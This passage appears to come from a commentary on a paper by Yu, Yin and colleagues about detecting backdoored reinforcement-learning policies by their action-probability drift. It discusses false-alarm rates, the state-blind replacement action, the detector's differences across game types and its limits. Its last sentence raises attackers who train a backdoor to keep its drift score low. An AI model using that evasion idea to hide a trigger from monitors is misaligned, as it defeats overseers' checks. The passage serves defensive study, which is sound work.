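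False alarms could still be a problem, because the system sets its thresholds so that 5% of normal runs exceed them. If it detects 90% of triggered runs and one run in 1,000 is triggered, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to review a recording, but here an alarm can change what the policy does.

The replacement action depends on the time step and ignores the current state. In the clinic, a patient in week three would get the most common treatment for that week, regardless of their symptom score. A safer override might return to current practice or refer the decision to a doctor.

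The warning sign also differs between environments. In single-player games, drift scores were more widely spread for backdoored policies than for clean ones. In a competitive wrestling game, the backdoored policies' scores were unusually concentrated, so Yu, Yin and colleagues use a different version of the detector for tasks with several agents. They say the detector may need recalibration when opponents change or the policy is updated. This makes it a poor fit for online training, where the action probabilities are supposed to change. They also leave to future work attackers who know about the detector and train the backdoor to keep its drift score low.
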